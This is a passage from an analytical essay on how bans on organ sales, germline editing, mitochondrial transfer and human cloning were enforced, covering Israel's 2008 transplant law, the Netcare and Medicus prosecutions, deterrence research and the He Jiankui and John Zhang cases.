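Israel's *Organ Transplant Act* (2008) took effect on 1 May of that year. It allows an Israeli institution to help pay for a transplant abroad only if the operation complies with local law and nobody bought or sold the organ. The institution therefore can't pay for a bought kidney, even in a country that tolerates the trade. According to Lavee, insurers were soon ordered to stop reimbursing all transplants in countries known for illegal organ procurement or trade, so they didn't have to investigate each donor. *The Science and Social Necessity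 of Deceased Organ Donation* reports that a court dismissed one patient's claim against the Phoenix Insurance Company, which had refused to cover a transplant in Kosovo.

The Act also sets a prison term of up to three years for brokers, even for operations abroad. But it sets no penalty for patients who buy a kidney for themselves, or for people who buy one for a parent or child, so the expected penalty for these buyers, p × S, was zero. Orr found that at first the authorities mostly pursued brokers who had cheated or threatened someone, while others worked openly.

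Insurers could stop purchases that the police could not, because insurers did not have to prove that an organ had been bought. Even if buying had been an offence, prosecutors would have needed evidence of the payment from abroad. An insurer could refuse to pay until the patient showed that the organ had been obtained lawfully. After 2008, according to Orr, the public funds paid only when they were convinced that the organ came from a deceased donor and that nobody had sold it. The funds also had far more to lose than a broker did, because they operated under government supervision and could not move to another country.

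### The fall in transplants abroad

*Promoting organ donation by prioritizing registered donors in organ allocation* (Lavee, 2021) gives the number of Israelis who had a kidney transplant abroad each year from 2001 to 2017. *Emergence of an Israel faith-based community organization facilitating live donor kidney transplantation* (Wasser, Boner and colleagues, 2018) gives the length of the waiting list in Israel.

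| Year | Kidney transplants abroad | Waiting list in Israel |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 106 | 453 |
| 2005 | 148 | 487 |
| 2006 | 155 | 490 |
| 2007 | 143 | 518 |
| 2008 | 89 | 540 |
| 2009 | 55 | 598 |
| 2010 | 40 | 690 |
| 2011 | 35 | 733 |
| 2014 | 43 | 762 |
| 2017 | 44 | 847 |

*Impact of legal measures prevent transplant tourism* (Padilla, Danovitch and Lavee, 2013) compares the peak of 155 transplants abroad in 2006 with the 35 in 2011, a fall of 77%. *Effect of a legal initiative on deceased- and living-donor kidney transplantation in Israel* (Ashkenazi, Rahamimov and colleagues, 2013) compares two three-year periods, and reports a median of 143 transplants abroad a year in 2006–2008 and fewer than 45 in 2009–2011. The law was already in force for eight months of the first period, but this makes little difference because the median of three yearly counts is the middle count.

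The size of the decline depends more on the starting year. In 2001–2003, 60 to 73 Israelis a year had a kidney transplant abroad. The average for 2009–2017 was 42, which is 72% below the average for 2005–2007 but only 37% below the average for 2001–2003. Much of the law's effect was to reverse a recent increase.

The timing of the drop fits the law well. If Israelis had kept going abroad at the 2007 rate of 12 a month until the end of April 2008, about 48 of that year's 89 transplants would have taken place before the law took effect. The other 41 would have been spread over eight months, or about five a month, compared with fewer than five a month in 2009. Monthly figures would show whether the drop began when the law took effect.

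The fall is also unlikely to be due to patients hiding their trips. The funds still paid for treatment after a transplant abroad, so a patient who concealed a new kidney would have had to pay for that care too. Lavee had campaigned for the law and Ashkenazi ran the national transplant centre, so both had reasons to want the law to succeed, but their hopes could have had little effect on a simple count.

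A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the law. Researchers would also need to look at a similar country whose insurers kept paying, and neither study did. Other countries also acted at about the same time. China began to restrict transplants for foreigners in 2007, and police in Kosovo raided the Medicus clinic in November 2008. Most importantly, the Philippines closed its hospitals to most foreign buyers in the same month that Israel's law took effect.

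### The Philippine ban on foreign patients

Foreigners received about half of the kidneys transplanted in the Philippines in 2007. Officials had tried to limit them to 10% of transplants, but several hospitals ignored the limit. Many doctors sold foreign patients a complete package and found the donor themselves, so they had a strong reason not to ask too many questions. In May 2008 the health department barred foreigners from receiving kidneys from living Filipinos unrelated to them. It granted some humanitarian exemptions at first, but the number of foreign recipients fell from 531 in 2007 to two in 2011, according to Padilla and colleagues.

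Like Israel's insurance rule, this ban could be enforced without proof of payment. An official only had to establish that the patient was foreign and that the donor was an unrelated Filipino. Patients could still lie about being related, and some presented certificates from diplomats to support the claim. The ban also did little for Filipinos who sold kidneys to other Filipinos, and that trade continued.

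The experience of the two countries, which Padilla and colleagues call a "natural experiment", is poorly suited to separating the effects of the two measures because they began within weeks of each other. But Israel's law can't explain most of the Philippine fall. Even if all 143 Israelis who got a kidney abroad in 2007 had gone to the Philippines, they would have made up only 27% of the foreign patients there.

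The Philippine ban could explain more of the fall in Israel, but Israelis also had other destinations, and brokers had replaced lost ones before. In 2003 the police broke up a network that took Israelis to Durban, South Africa, for kidneys from Brazilian sellers. Insurers kept paying, though, and the number of Israelis who had a kidney transplant abroad rose from 67 that year to 148 in 2005. Brokers lost several routes around 2008 and again opened new ones, but far fewer patients used them.

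The two measures probably reinforced each other. If only Israel had acted, Filipino sellers would still have had Japanese and Saudi buyers, and insured Israelis could have gone to another country if the Philippines had acted alone. Because both countries acted, brokers had to find new hospitals and surgeons just when their Israeli customers had less money to spend.

### Where the trade went

Until 2007, Israelis who bought kidneys went mainly to South Africa, the Philippines, China and Ukraine. Orr lists the later destinations as Kosovo, Sri Lanka, Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Panama, Ecuador, Costa Rica and Egypt. A 2015 European Parliament report, cited in the Haaretz article *Israel became hub in international organ trade over past decade*, has a similar list that also includes Colombia and the United States.

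This is clear evidence of displacement, but only a minority of patients switched to the new places. Complete displacement would have kept the total near its earlier level of about 150 a year. Tablet reports that most of the transplants Israelis still received abroad in 2013 were lawful, because many countries allocate some organs to foreigners.

But the brokers could look for customers elsewhere. The Medicus clinic also treated patients from Canada, Germany and the United States, according to The Daily Beast's *Israel’s Campaign To Halt Organ Trafficking Tourism*. Nobody has a reliable count of the world trade, so some of the kidneys Israelis stopped buying may have gone to other foreigners. The George Institute, a medical research organisation, believes unethical transplants have declined somewhat worldwide but keep taking new forms.

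There is little recent evidence about where patients go to buy organs. The sentence in the Moscow kidney case came only in November 2026, but the case dates back 20 years, as The Standard notes, so it reveals little about where patients go now. The 2026 report on Pakistan's kidney trade is more informative because it describes networks that are still active. But it doesn't show that the trade moved there from Israel or the Philippines, and Pakistan was already a major source of purchased kidneys long before 2008.

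### Lawful donors and outside pressure

Israel also tried to give patients an alternative. The state pays living donors a standard sum for their losses and reimburses costs such as insurance, psychological care and convalescence. A board must interview the donor and recipient and be satisfied that the donor is not acting for a reward, or even for these permitted payments. Kilya (2025), the website of a charity that finds donors, lists a travel refund of 3,017 shekels that requires no receipts. Compensation can be hard to distinguish from payment, and Orr mentions concern that people without jobs also received money for lost work.

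Israelis who register as organ donors, and close relatives of people who have donated, also get some priority if they need a transplant. The share of families who agreed to donate a dead relative's organs rose from 45% in 2007 to 65% in 2018. In *Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law*, Berzon (2018) suspects that publicity did more than the priority rule to persuade people to register, because registrations surged during the media campaign and then dropped off. Berzon also objects that the rule punishes patients who failed to register out of ignorance.

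*Ten years of Israel's organ transplant law* attributes part of the decline in transplant tourism to the support for living donors. That support can explain only a small part of the early decline. Ashkenazi and colleagues found that the median number of living-donor transplants in Israel rose by 22 between their two periods, from 56 a year to 78, with a peak of 117 in 2011. Transplants abroad fell by about 100. The charity Matnat Chaim ("Gift of Life"), which later found many of the donors, arranged only four transplants in 2009 and 11 in 2010, when most of the fall had already happened.

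Most patients who would have gone abroad therefore had to wait. The waiting list grew by about 22 people a year between 2004 and 2007, and by about 54 a year over the next four years. Some of those who waited presumably died before they got a kidney, and the count of transplants abroad does not include those deaths.

Lawful donation grew much faster later. Matnat Chaim arranged 127 transplants in 2016, mostly with Orthodox Jewish donors who gave a kidney to a stranger. Living donations reached 222 that year, up from 78 in 2010, and the waiting list stopped growing. Transplants abroad barely changed over the same years, which again suggests that lawful donations did not cause the original fall. But they may have helped keep the ban in place. Desperate patients had once pressed the funds into paying for bought kidneys, and a growing waiting list could have renewed that pressure.

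Pressure from doctors is a different kind of explanation, because it helped to produce the law. Most members of the parliamentary committee on the issue at first favoured legalising payment for organs. Orr reports that senior Israeli doctors described the criticism they faced at international meetings, and that World Health Organization representatives came to argue against legalisation. Efrat also mentions concern about Israel's reputation abroad.

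Orr's interviews suggest that this pressure did not make doctors and patients ashamed enough to reduce the trade by itself. Many Israelis still saw a kidney sale as good for both sides, and public health providers still carried out some of the tests that patients needed before they left. Taiwan's experience suggests the same. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the human rights lawyer David Matas told Canadian legislators that Taiwan first relied on professional standards to keep patients from going to China, then passed a law because these did not work very well.

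In *Combating the kidney commerce*, Efrat found that doctors had won bans in both Israel and Pakistan, but neither government fully enforced them. The number of Israelis buying organs abroad still fell sharply, which makes sense if the insurance rule caused most of the drop.

### When buyers pay for themselves

The Israeli rule could have such a large effect because a few lawful institutions helped to pay for most of the forbidden practice. Ending reimbursement prevents only the purchases that involve an insurer's money and that patients can't fund another way. If the rule caused the whole 72% fall from the 2005–2007 average, and all the earlier transplants involved bought organs, then insurers must have contributed to at least 72% of purchases, and at least 72% of those patients must have been unable to replace the money. In a country where insurers contribute to only 10% of purchases, the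 same rule could prevent at most 10% of them.

Most countries are probably closer to the second case. Lavee told The Daily Beast that American and European patients also went to China for organs, but that the Israelis were almost the only ones whose insurers paid. A ban on reimbursement would not have affected the others.

It also did not stop Israelis who could pay for a transplant themselves or raise the money from friends, employers or charities, as Tati had done. When the police raided the Medicus clinic, six months after the law took effect, they found an elderly Israeli who had paid €90,000 for his transplant. Orr concludes that patients could still buy a kidney fairly easily but had much more trouble getting reimbursed.

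Brokers can also look for cheaper hospitals. One Israeli woman told The Daily Beast that her transplant abroad had cost a total of $28,000, with a kidney that she said a relative had donated. In 2007, a broker promised a young Israeli $7,000 for a kidney. Together, those amounts come to $35,000 before the broker's fee, much less than Tati's insurer contributed. Many families could borrow that much. Their bank would have no medical file to check, and a payment to a foreign clinic for a bought kidney looks the same as one for a lawful operation.

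## Prosecution, punishment and escape to other countries

A prosecutor, unlike an Israeli insurer, has to prove that someone sold the organ, and often needs witnesses, bank records and suspects from several countries. Prosecutors in South Africa and Kosovo brought such cases after hospitals there transplanted bought kidneys into foreign patients. The South African case lasted nine years and the Kosovo case almost 17, and neither country secured a lasting conviction of a surgeon.

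### Netcare

In 2001 an Israeli broker, Ilan Perry, agreed with Netcare, a South African private hospital company, to bring patients from Israel and people willing to sell them a kidney. Netcare would provide the transplants. Ambagtsheer (2021), in *Understanding the challenges to investigating and prosecuting organ trafficking*, counts 224 illegal operations by the end of 2003, about 100 of them at St Augustine's Hospital in Durban.

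Patients paid up to $120,000. Sellers from Israel and Romania got about $20,000, until the brokers found Brazilians who would accept $3,000 to $8,000. *Organ Trade* (Ambagtsheer, 2017) reports that Gaddy Tauber, who organised the recruitment in Brazil, received $10,000 for each successful transplant. Perry paid Netcare's local subsidiary, which then paid the surgeons, according to UNODC. He paid Jeffrey Kallmeyer, the kidney specialist who referred the patients, directly into a Canadian bank account.

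Many people noticed the scheme before the police did. Employees at the hospital and the blood bank asked their superiors what was going on. A transplant surgeon in Cape Town wrote an open letter to warn colleagues, and foreign surgeons confronted the South Africans at a conference in the United States. The police began to investigate only in 2003, when a whistleblower came to them. They planned an undercover operation at St Augustine's, but the hidden video equipment failed. Then another broker, Shushan Meir, complained to the police that a seller had run off with $18,000 before surgery. The police arrested both Meir and the seller, and then had enough evidence for a search warrant.

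The search produced strong evidence. A register listed each transplant and the surgeons who had performed it. Blood bank records showed that staff had tested one patient against several possible donors, which they would have had no reason to do if the donor were the patient's cousin. A typist swore that her superiors had told her to change "non-related" to "related" in letters.

The law was much weaker than the evidence. South Africa had no statute against trafficking people for their organs, and its Human Tissue Act of 1983 banned selling an organ but not buying one. A consultant to the prosecution recalled having to read three sections of the Act together to find an offence. Investigators thought they could have charged a hundred people, but had money for only about a dozen defendants and confined the case to Durban.

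They then waited four years for Israel to send statements from patients and sellers. German police arrested Perry at an airport in 2006, but Germany had no suitable treaty with South Africa and declined to extradite him. He went home to Israel, where brokering a transplant abroad was not yet a crime. The prosecutor withdrew the charges provisionally, and a new prosecutor brought them back in 2010.

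That November, Netcare's subsidiary pleaded guilty to 102 counts. The plea covered 109 operations, including five in which the donor was a minor (UNODC, *State v. Netcare Kwa-Zulu Limited*). The company paid a R4 million fine, a R3.8 million confiscation order and R20,000 for the counts that involved minors (SAnews, *Hospital convicted for unlawful transplants*). The total was about $1.1 million at the time. In exchange for the plea, prosecutors dropped the charges against the parent company and its chief executive (Nair, 2010, *Netcare fined R4m for illegal transplants*). Netcare admitted that some employees must have known the operations were illegal, but said they had ignored its internal policies (quoted in Fin24, 2010, *Netcare fined for illicit transplants*).

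The prosecutor said that the confiscation alone exceeded Netcare's estimated profit, according to an article published by Stellenbosch University. If the profit was just under R3.8 million and the total penalty was R7.82 million, a company would have expected to lose money on the scheme only if it put its chance of punishment above about 49%. This calculation leaves out legal costs and seven years of bad publicity, which may have hurt more than the fine.

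In December 2010 Kallmeyer, who was 76 and living in Canada, paid R150,000 to settle 90 counts, or about $240 per count. He was the sixth person convicted, according to the South African Government's *Police secure further conviction in human organ transplant case* (2010), which valued the transplants at more than R21 million. The others convicted included a broker, an interpreter and one patient.

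Four surgeons and two transplant coordinators denied the charges, and in 2011 they asked the High Court in Durban to end the prosecution permanently. They said the delay had made them lose witnesses and caused them anxiety, depression and public humiliation. In December 2012 the court agreed that there had been an "inordinate delay". The surgeons were never legally punished, but their complaint supports Nagin's point that an accusation can badly hurt a professional even without a conviction.

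Brazil was more successful with the same evidence, and its courts imprisoned Tauber, his partner Ivan da Silva and nine others. Tauber and da Silva were each sentenced to 11 years, later reduced to eight.

### Medicus

Lutfi Dervishi, a urologist, owned the Medicus clinic near Pristina. At a medical congress in Istanbul in 2005 he said he wanted to offer kidney transplants, and someone gave him the contact details of Yusuf Sonmez, a Turkish transplant surgeon. Kosovo's health law forbade all transplants, but the health ministry licensed Sonmez to practise, and in May 2008 one of its offices issued a document that purported to approve transplants from living donors. The clinic performed at least 24 transplants between March and November that year.

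Airport officials in Pristina knew of Sonmez's past in illegal transplants and noticed that he flew in often. They wondered why foreigners arrived with letters saying they had come for heart treatment, since Kosovo has no reputation for it. An investigator compared the letters and worked out when one visitor would fly home, and officers stopped the man at the airport on 4 November 2008. He looked unwell, and eventually showed them the scar where a surgeon had removed his kidney. OCCRP's *Kosovo Five Convicted of Organ Trafficking* repeats a different version, in which he collapsed and told the authorities that someone had stolen his kidney. The police searched the clinic and found the man who had received the kidney.

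The Basic Court of Pristina (2013) listed what nine patients had paid. One found Sonmez online, dealt with him directly and paid €25,000. The others paid between about €65,000 and €130,000, usually through brokers. One patient's price is weak evidence, but it suggests that brokers could have cut their prices a great deal and still covered the cost of surgery. Most of the traceable money went to the bank account of Moshe Harel, an Israeli broker, who wired funds on to Sonmez.

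Seven sellers testified, and only one had received the full price.

| Operation in 2008 | Promised to the seller | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| 19 June | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 24 July | €10,000 | about €8,100 |
| 9 September | $30,000 | $1,000, from the patient's brother |
| 21 October | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| 26 October | €10,000 | $8,500 |
| 31 October | $20,000 | nothing |

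Intermediaries told two of these sellers that they would get the rest only if they recruited others. One intermediary also threatened a seller to keep him quiet.

Balkan Insight (2018) reported that a court later found the operations had earned the clinic about €679,000. That is very close to the sum of the nine payments at 2008 exchange rates, so it is probably what those patients paid the whole network. If so, the clinic itself earned less than €679,000, and the network earned more than that from all 24 patients.

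The prosecution had better law to work with than South Africa's, because Kosovo had a modern statute against human trafficking that covered organ removal. The European Union's justice mission, EULEX, supplied experienced prosecutors and judges. In April 2013 the court sentenced Dervishi to eight years in prison and his son Arban, who managed the clinic, to seven years and three months. The head anaesthetist, Sokol Hajdini, got three years. The court also ordered the Dervishis to pay €15,000 to each of the seven sellers. But the charge of unlawful medical practice, which would have been the easiest to prove, had expired.

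Problems with the search then undermined the case. Local judges had refused to issue a warrant on the day, and some testified that they were off duty and would not have been paid. A EULEX prosecutor believed the judges were protecting a clinic with political connections. The trial court accepted the evidence anyway, but the Court of Appeals excluded it in 2015, which reduced the number of proven transplants from 24 to seven. India's Supreme Court, by contrast, allowed evidence from an illegal search in the Gurugram ultrasound case, and the prosecution continued.

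Kosovo's Supreme Court ordered a retrial in 2016. By the time it began, Arban Dervishi had left the country, according to Exit's *Organ Trafficking Case Reopened in Kosovo Court*. At the retrial, in May 2018, the court again convicted his father and Hajdini but gave them lighter sentences, and six months later the Court of Appeals ordered another retrial, BIRN reported. In *Kosovo's Medicus Case* (2018), Pineles, one of the judges from the first trial, complained that six years of work had gone to waste. In June 2023 the Basic Court acquitted both Dervishis and Hajdini because it found the charges unproven. The Court of Appeals upheld the acquittals in October 2025, according to Periskopi's *The Court of Appeals confirms the free trial against the accused* (2025).

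A proper warrant might have saved the case, but Ambagtsheer describes many other problems. Some countries would not help Kosovo because they did not recognise it as a state. Clinic employees feared for their jobs, and someone threatened one seller's family days before he was due to testify. The court heard the case only three or four days a month. Sonmez fled before the search. The authorities released Harel on humanitarian grounds after he promised to return, but he did not.

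Kosovo's courts could not hold Harel, but his own country, Israel, prosecuted him. EULEX asked Israel for help in 2010, and Israeli police opened their own investigation. In 2016, Harel and Zaki Shapira, an Israeli transplant surgeon who had worked with Sonmez, pleaded guilty in Israel under the 2008 law to brokering organs.

### How many traffickers are convicted

In 2021, Ambagtsheer found 14 convictions involving payment for organs in UNODC's case law database, plus one for trafficking a person for organ removal. Global Financial Integrity estimates that there are close to 12,000 illegal transplants a year. If all 14 convictions fell in the two decades to 2020 and the trade was that large throughout, there was about one conviction for every 17,000 transplants. Ambagtsheer also cites a lower WHO estimate of about 5,000 transplants a year, at which the rate would be about one conviction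 for every 7,000.

Both numbers in this ratio are unreliable. The database is incomplete because it contains only what governments and researchers send to UNODC. The Netcare affair alone led to six convictions in South Africa and 11 people imprisoned in Brazil, which is more than 14, so the database must have missed some people or counted several of them as one case. A study by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had already found three convictions for trafficking for organ removal by 2013, while the database had one in 2021.

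The estimate of 12,000 is even weaker. It is 10% of the roughly 120,000 transplants that hospitals worldwide reported for 2014, and the 10% comes from a 2007 WHO estimate that 5% to 10% of transplants were illegal. Hospitals reported about 172,000 transplants in 2023, so the same percentages would now give 8,600 to 17,000 illegal ones, although nobody has observed such an increase. Because the estimate is a fixed share of all reported transplants, lawful transplants raise it too.

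An updated count of convictions would also have to subtract some, because Kosovo's courts have now overturned the main Medicus convictions. It would add the Moscow court's 12-year sentence and a British case from 2023, in which a jury convicted the Nigerian senator Ike Ekweremadu, his wife and a doctor of conspiring to bring a young man from Lagos to London for his kidney. The senator got nine years and eight months. No transplant took place, because the London hospital refused to perform it, and the young man later went to the police. A handful of new cases in five years does not change the overall pattern much.

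Even if the database missed nine convictions in ten and the trade were only a tenth as large as the 12,000 estimate, there would be just one conviction for every 170 transplants. A surgeon's risk over a career is higher, since one conviction can cover a hundred operations, as Netcare's did. But most people in the trade could reasonably expect never to be tried.

The American case against Levy Izhak Rosenbaum suggests that a successful prosecution needs proof of payment and a suspect, witnesses and court in the same country. Rosenbaum had been brokering kidneys since at least 2001. The FBI learned of him by chance in 2008, when an informant in a corruption inquiry mentioned that his wife's grandfather was buying a kidney. An agent posed as the informant's secretary, said her uncle needed a transplant and recorded Rosenbaum quoting a price of $160,000 and explaining how to deceive the hospital.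 He pleaded guilty in 2011 and was sentenced to two and a half years in prison. It was reportedly the first conviction under the American ban on organ sales, 27 years after Congress passed it. The agent had proof of the payment before any surgery took place, whereas prosecutors in Durban and Pristina had to reconstruct payments afterwards, from people who had gone home.

### Certainty, severity and delay

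Nagin concluded that longer sentences deter people less than a higher chance of getting caught. Some of the best evidence comes from events that changed only one of the two. After terrorists bombed a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions across the city. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) found that car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks, but little or not at all one or two blocks away. This suggests that visible police deter crime only in the immediate area.

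Harsher penalties have some effect too. In 2006 Italy released more than 20,000 prisoners early, on condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would serve their remaining time on top of the new sentence. The remaining time depended mostly on when a prisoner had started his sentence, so it varied between otherwise similar people. *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) found that each extra month of remaining time reduced the chance of reoffending by about 1.3%. By contrast, Lee and McCrary found that offending in Florida barely fell when young people turned 18, even though adult courts punish much more harshly than juvenile courts. Many teenagers may not know or think about the difference, whereas the Italian prisoners knew exactly how many months would be added to a new sentence.

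Making punishment certain does not always reduce crime either. In 2009, researchers reported dramatic results from a Hawaiian programme that jailed probationers for a few days after every failed drug test. A later trial at four sites on the American mainland found no overall reduction in new arrests.

Most of these offenders have little in common with a surgeon. The officials and contractors who built village roads in Indonesia, studied by Olken (2007) in *Monitoring Corruption*, are closer. The government told randomly chosen villages that their project was certain to be audited, compared with the usual 4% chance. Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points. This is a large effect, but a good deal of money still disappeared when everyone knew the auditors were coming. Simpson and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, reviewed studies of companies and their managers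 and found little sign that legal penalties alone deterred anyone. Results were better where regulators combined penalties with inspections and other measures.

Delay weakens a penalty further. If a person discounts the future at 10% a year, a punishment that arrives after t years counts for only 1 / 1.1^t of its size when they decide whether to offend. A delay of nine years, the length of the Netcare case, reduces it to 42%. A delay of 17 years reduces it to 20%, so an eight-year sentence would deter about as much as an immediate one of 19 months. Finishing cases within two years could therefore add more deterrence than doubling the maximum sentence.

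### The Shenzhen verdict

China punished He Jiankui much faster. His experiment became public in November 2018, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him on 30 December 2019. Investigators had advantages that prosecutors in the organ cases lacked, since he had described the work on stage in Hong Kong and the suspects, clinic and patients were all in China.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist, was charged with illegal medical practice because he had no doctor's qualification. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, the court held that he and two colleagues had pursued fame and profit, deliberately broken the rules on research and fertility treatment, and forged ethics documents. All three pleaded guilty. The court also confirmed that a second woman had given birth, which brought the number of gene-edited children to three.

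| Defendant | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui | 3 years | 3 million yuan (about $430,000) |
| Zhang Renli, of a Guangdong medical institute | 2 years | 1 million yuan |
| Qin Jinzhou, of He's university | 18 months, suspended for two years | 500,000 yuan |

The maximum sentence for this offence was three years unless the court found that a patient had suffered serious harm. The authorities also banned the men for life from fertility work and from public research funding. The charge was possible only because the men happened not to be qualified doctors. A qualified doctor who did the same thing might have broken only the 2003 guideline, which set out no penalties.

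China closed this gap soon afterward. An amendment to its criminal law, in force since March 2021, makes it an offence to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The sentence is up to three years in serious cases and three to seven in especially serious ones. A new civil code requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics. In 2024 the science ministry issued guidelines that again ruled out clinical use of germline editing. Laboratory research on embryos remains legal, as in many countries.

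He Jiankui left prison in April 2022. Later that year he announced a laboratory in Beijing to develop affordable gene therapies for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. In 2023 Hong Kong gave him a visa under a scheme for talented people, then cancelled it within days because it suspected him of making false statements. That summer he proposed introducing a mutation that may protect against Alzheimer's disease into mouse embryos, and then into human embryos that could not develop into a child. In 2024 he told a Japanese newspaper that he had resumed research on discarded human embryos and would obey the rules.

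Prison stopped He Jiankui for three years, and he is not known to have started another pregnancy, but he does not seem to have changed his mind about the goal. Nobody else, in China or elsewhere, is known to have repeated the experiment. It is hard to tell how much the verdict contributed to this, because the technique is still unreliable and He's reputation had collapsed a year before the court ruled.

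### A letter to John Zhang

A regulator can sometimes stop a practice without a trial. John Zhang, the New York fertility doctor who later discussed a Chinese clinic with He Jiankui, treated a Jordanian woman who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease of the nervous system. She carried a mutation that causes the disease in her mitochondria, which supply cells with energy and have their own DNA. Children inherit this DNA from their mother.

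Zhang's team moved the nuclear DNA from the woman's egg into a donor's egg that had healthy mitochondria and whose own nuclear DNA had been removed. They fertilised this egg with her husband's sperm in New York, then sent the embryo to Mexico, where a doctor transferred it to her womb. A boy was born in April 2016, carrying a small amount of the mutation. Zhang told New Scientist that he had chosen Mexico because "there are no rules" there.

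In the United States he could not have obtained permission. A company must apply to the FDA before testing a new treatment on people, and the trial may normally begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. Since December 2015, Congress has forbidden the FDA to spend money on even acknowledging an application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. The agency's silence might otherwise allow a trial to start after 30 days, so the law also requires the FDA to treat any such application as if it had never arrived. The waiting period therefore never starts, and the trial can never lawfully begin.

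This ban is effective at stopping lawful research and takes little effort to enforce, but it is strange. It has no criminal penalty of its own, and Congress has to renew it every year. It covers replacing diseased mitochondria as well as editing genes, though the risks differ. It also prevents the FDA from examining evidence that might show a treatment is safe. A congressional subcommittee dropped the clause in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

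Zhang founded a company, Darwin Life, to sell the technique, mainly to older women with fertility problems. MIT Technology Review reported a planned price of $80,000 to $120,000. The FDA refused his request for a meeting about a trial. In a letter on 4 August 2017, it told him that he could not legally use the technique in the United States or export embryos made with it, and objected that his companies were still advertising it.

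No American clinic is known to have offered the treatment openly since then. The FDA's letter imposed no fine, but Zhang had a strong reason to obey it. He depended on a licensed clinic in New York, and the agency could have gone to court to shut down at least the forbidden part of his business. Clinics had also stopped injecting material from donors' eggs into patients' eggs in 2001, after an FDA letter told them they needed the agency's permission.

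But the letter came 16 months after the boy's birth, and it did not stop doctors abroad from using the technique. The Nadiya clinic in Kyiv, which worked with Zhang's company, used a similar method for infertile women and had reported four births by mid-2018. A team in Greece reported six births in a trial with 25 couples, which the Greek authorities had approved. Britain legalised the treatment in 2015 for women at risk of passing on serious mitochondrial disease, and doctors in Newcastle announced in 2025 that eight children had been born. An American patient with enough money could still go to Kyiv, where the clinic had much less reason than the Newcastle doctors to follow up the children.

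### Places to go

Zhang's remark about Mexico may well have been wrong. *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, 2017) argued that the transfer broke Mexican federal regulations on fertility research, but Mexico is not known to have punished anyone for it. Kosovo also had a ban, on all transplants, yet a clinic there performed them for eight months. A country may attract violators simply because its officials are too few or too poorly informed to act, or because the violators have bribed them.

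Changing the local law to close such a gap is therefore often not enough. Finding the next gap also takes time. Israeli police investigating the Medicus brokers found them already buying plane tickets to a new country. Some governments will also keep a practice legal on purpose, because it brings in patients or because they see nothing wrong with it. The embryo-editing start-up that has reportedly looked at the United Arab Emirates would not need a corrupt official if it found a government that welcomed it.

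A government can instead ban its citizens from doing something anywhere in the world. Germany punishes Germans who trade in organs abroad. Taiwan extended its transplant law to its citizens' conduct overseas in 2015. In 2022 Britain did the same for its law on the organ trade, and Canada made it a crime to go abroad for an organ from someone who had not given informed consent. Under the Council of Europe's organ convention, governments are supposed to claim jurisdiction over offences their nationals commit abroad, though they can opt out of this rule.

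These laws are easy to pass, but prosecuting people under them is hard. The police need evidence from a country whose authorities may regard the act as legal or prefer not to know about it. The witnesses are a surgeon who would incriminate himself by testifying, a seller who has vanished, and a patient who is grateful for the transplant. One Israeli who had bought a kidney in Durban told researchers that she had been deliberately vague when the police questioned her, because the brokers had done her a favour.

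Bans on paying for surrogacy abroad can go unenforced even when parents bring the child home. Three Australian jurisdictions, including New South Wales, forbid residents to pay a surrogate abroad. Many Australians do so every year, and some have told a family court about it when applying for parental rights, but Australian courts are not known to have convicted any of them. A conviction would also punish the child, by taking away a parent or the family's money. Prosecutors would face the same dilemma with parents who returned with a gene-edited baby. They would find it easier to charge the doctor, if he returned to the country.

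A law that applies abroad works best against people who have something to lose in the country that passed it. A surgeon who flies out for a weekend of illegal operations still has a licence and a house at home. Brokers are more mobile, but they also have families and bank accounts, and Harel and Shapira ended up in an Israeli court. Someone willing to emigrate for good is much safer, as long as he stays in his new country. Brazil let Tauber out to visit his elderly mother in Israel in 2009, and he did not come back. He stayed free for four years, until he travelled through Rome, where airport police arrested him and Italy sent him back to Brazil.

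## Why no human clone is known to have been born

People who wanted to clone a child could take the work abroad, as John Zhang did with his embryo transfer, and several said they had done so, but nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. By that measure, the ban on reproductive cloning has done better than the bans on organ sales, fetal sex tests and heritable genome editing. However, authorities did little to enforce it, and cloning faces other obstacles, since it rarely works, even in animals, and few people seem to want it.

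### The people who tried

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult's udder cell. President Clinton soon stopped federal funding for human cloning and asked private scientists not to attempt it. Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, said in January 1998 that he would clone a human being anyway. *Does the FDA Have Authority to Regulate Human Cloning?* (Price 1998) reports that Seed hoped to raise $2 million for a for-profit clinic for infertile couples. Five days after news of his plan broke, the acting head of the FDA said on a radio talk show that anyone who cloned a person without the agency's permission would be breaking the law. Seed does not appear to have started work, but that may be because he lacked the money or the skill.

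Clonaid got a little further. The leader of the Raëlian sect founded it in 1997. *For Clonaid, a Trail of Unproven Claims* (Kolata and Chang, 2003) quotes its vice president as saying it was founded as "a project to create controversy". For three years it was just a post office box in the Bahamas. By the spring of 2001 its research director, the chemist Brigitte Boisselier, was talking about a secret American laboratory. The FDA's criminal investigators found the laboratory in a rented room of an abandoned high school in Nitro, West Virginia. Insects flew in through the open windows, and a graduate student was trying to extract eggs from slaughterhouse cow ovaries.

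The equipment, however, was excellent. Mark Hunt, a lawyer and former state legislator, had bought it to clone his son, who had died at ten months old. Boisselier spoke of a $1 million investment, but Hunt said he had spent less than $500,000, according to WWRN's *Lawyer severs ties with cloning group*. He promised the FDA that nobody would clone a human in Nitro until the legal position was clear, then closed the laboratory and broke with the sect. Losing Hunt probably hurt Clonaid more than losing the laboratory, because he had paid for the work. Boisselier also agreed to wait, Deseret News reported, but the agreement covered only the United States, and the company moved its operations abroad.

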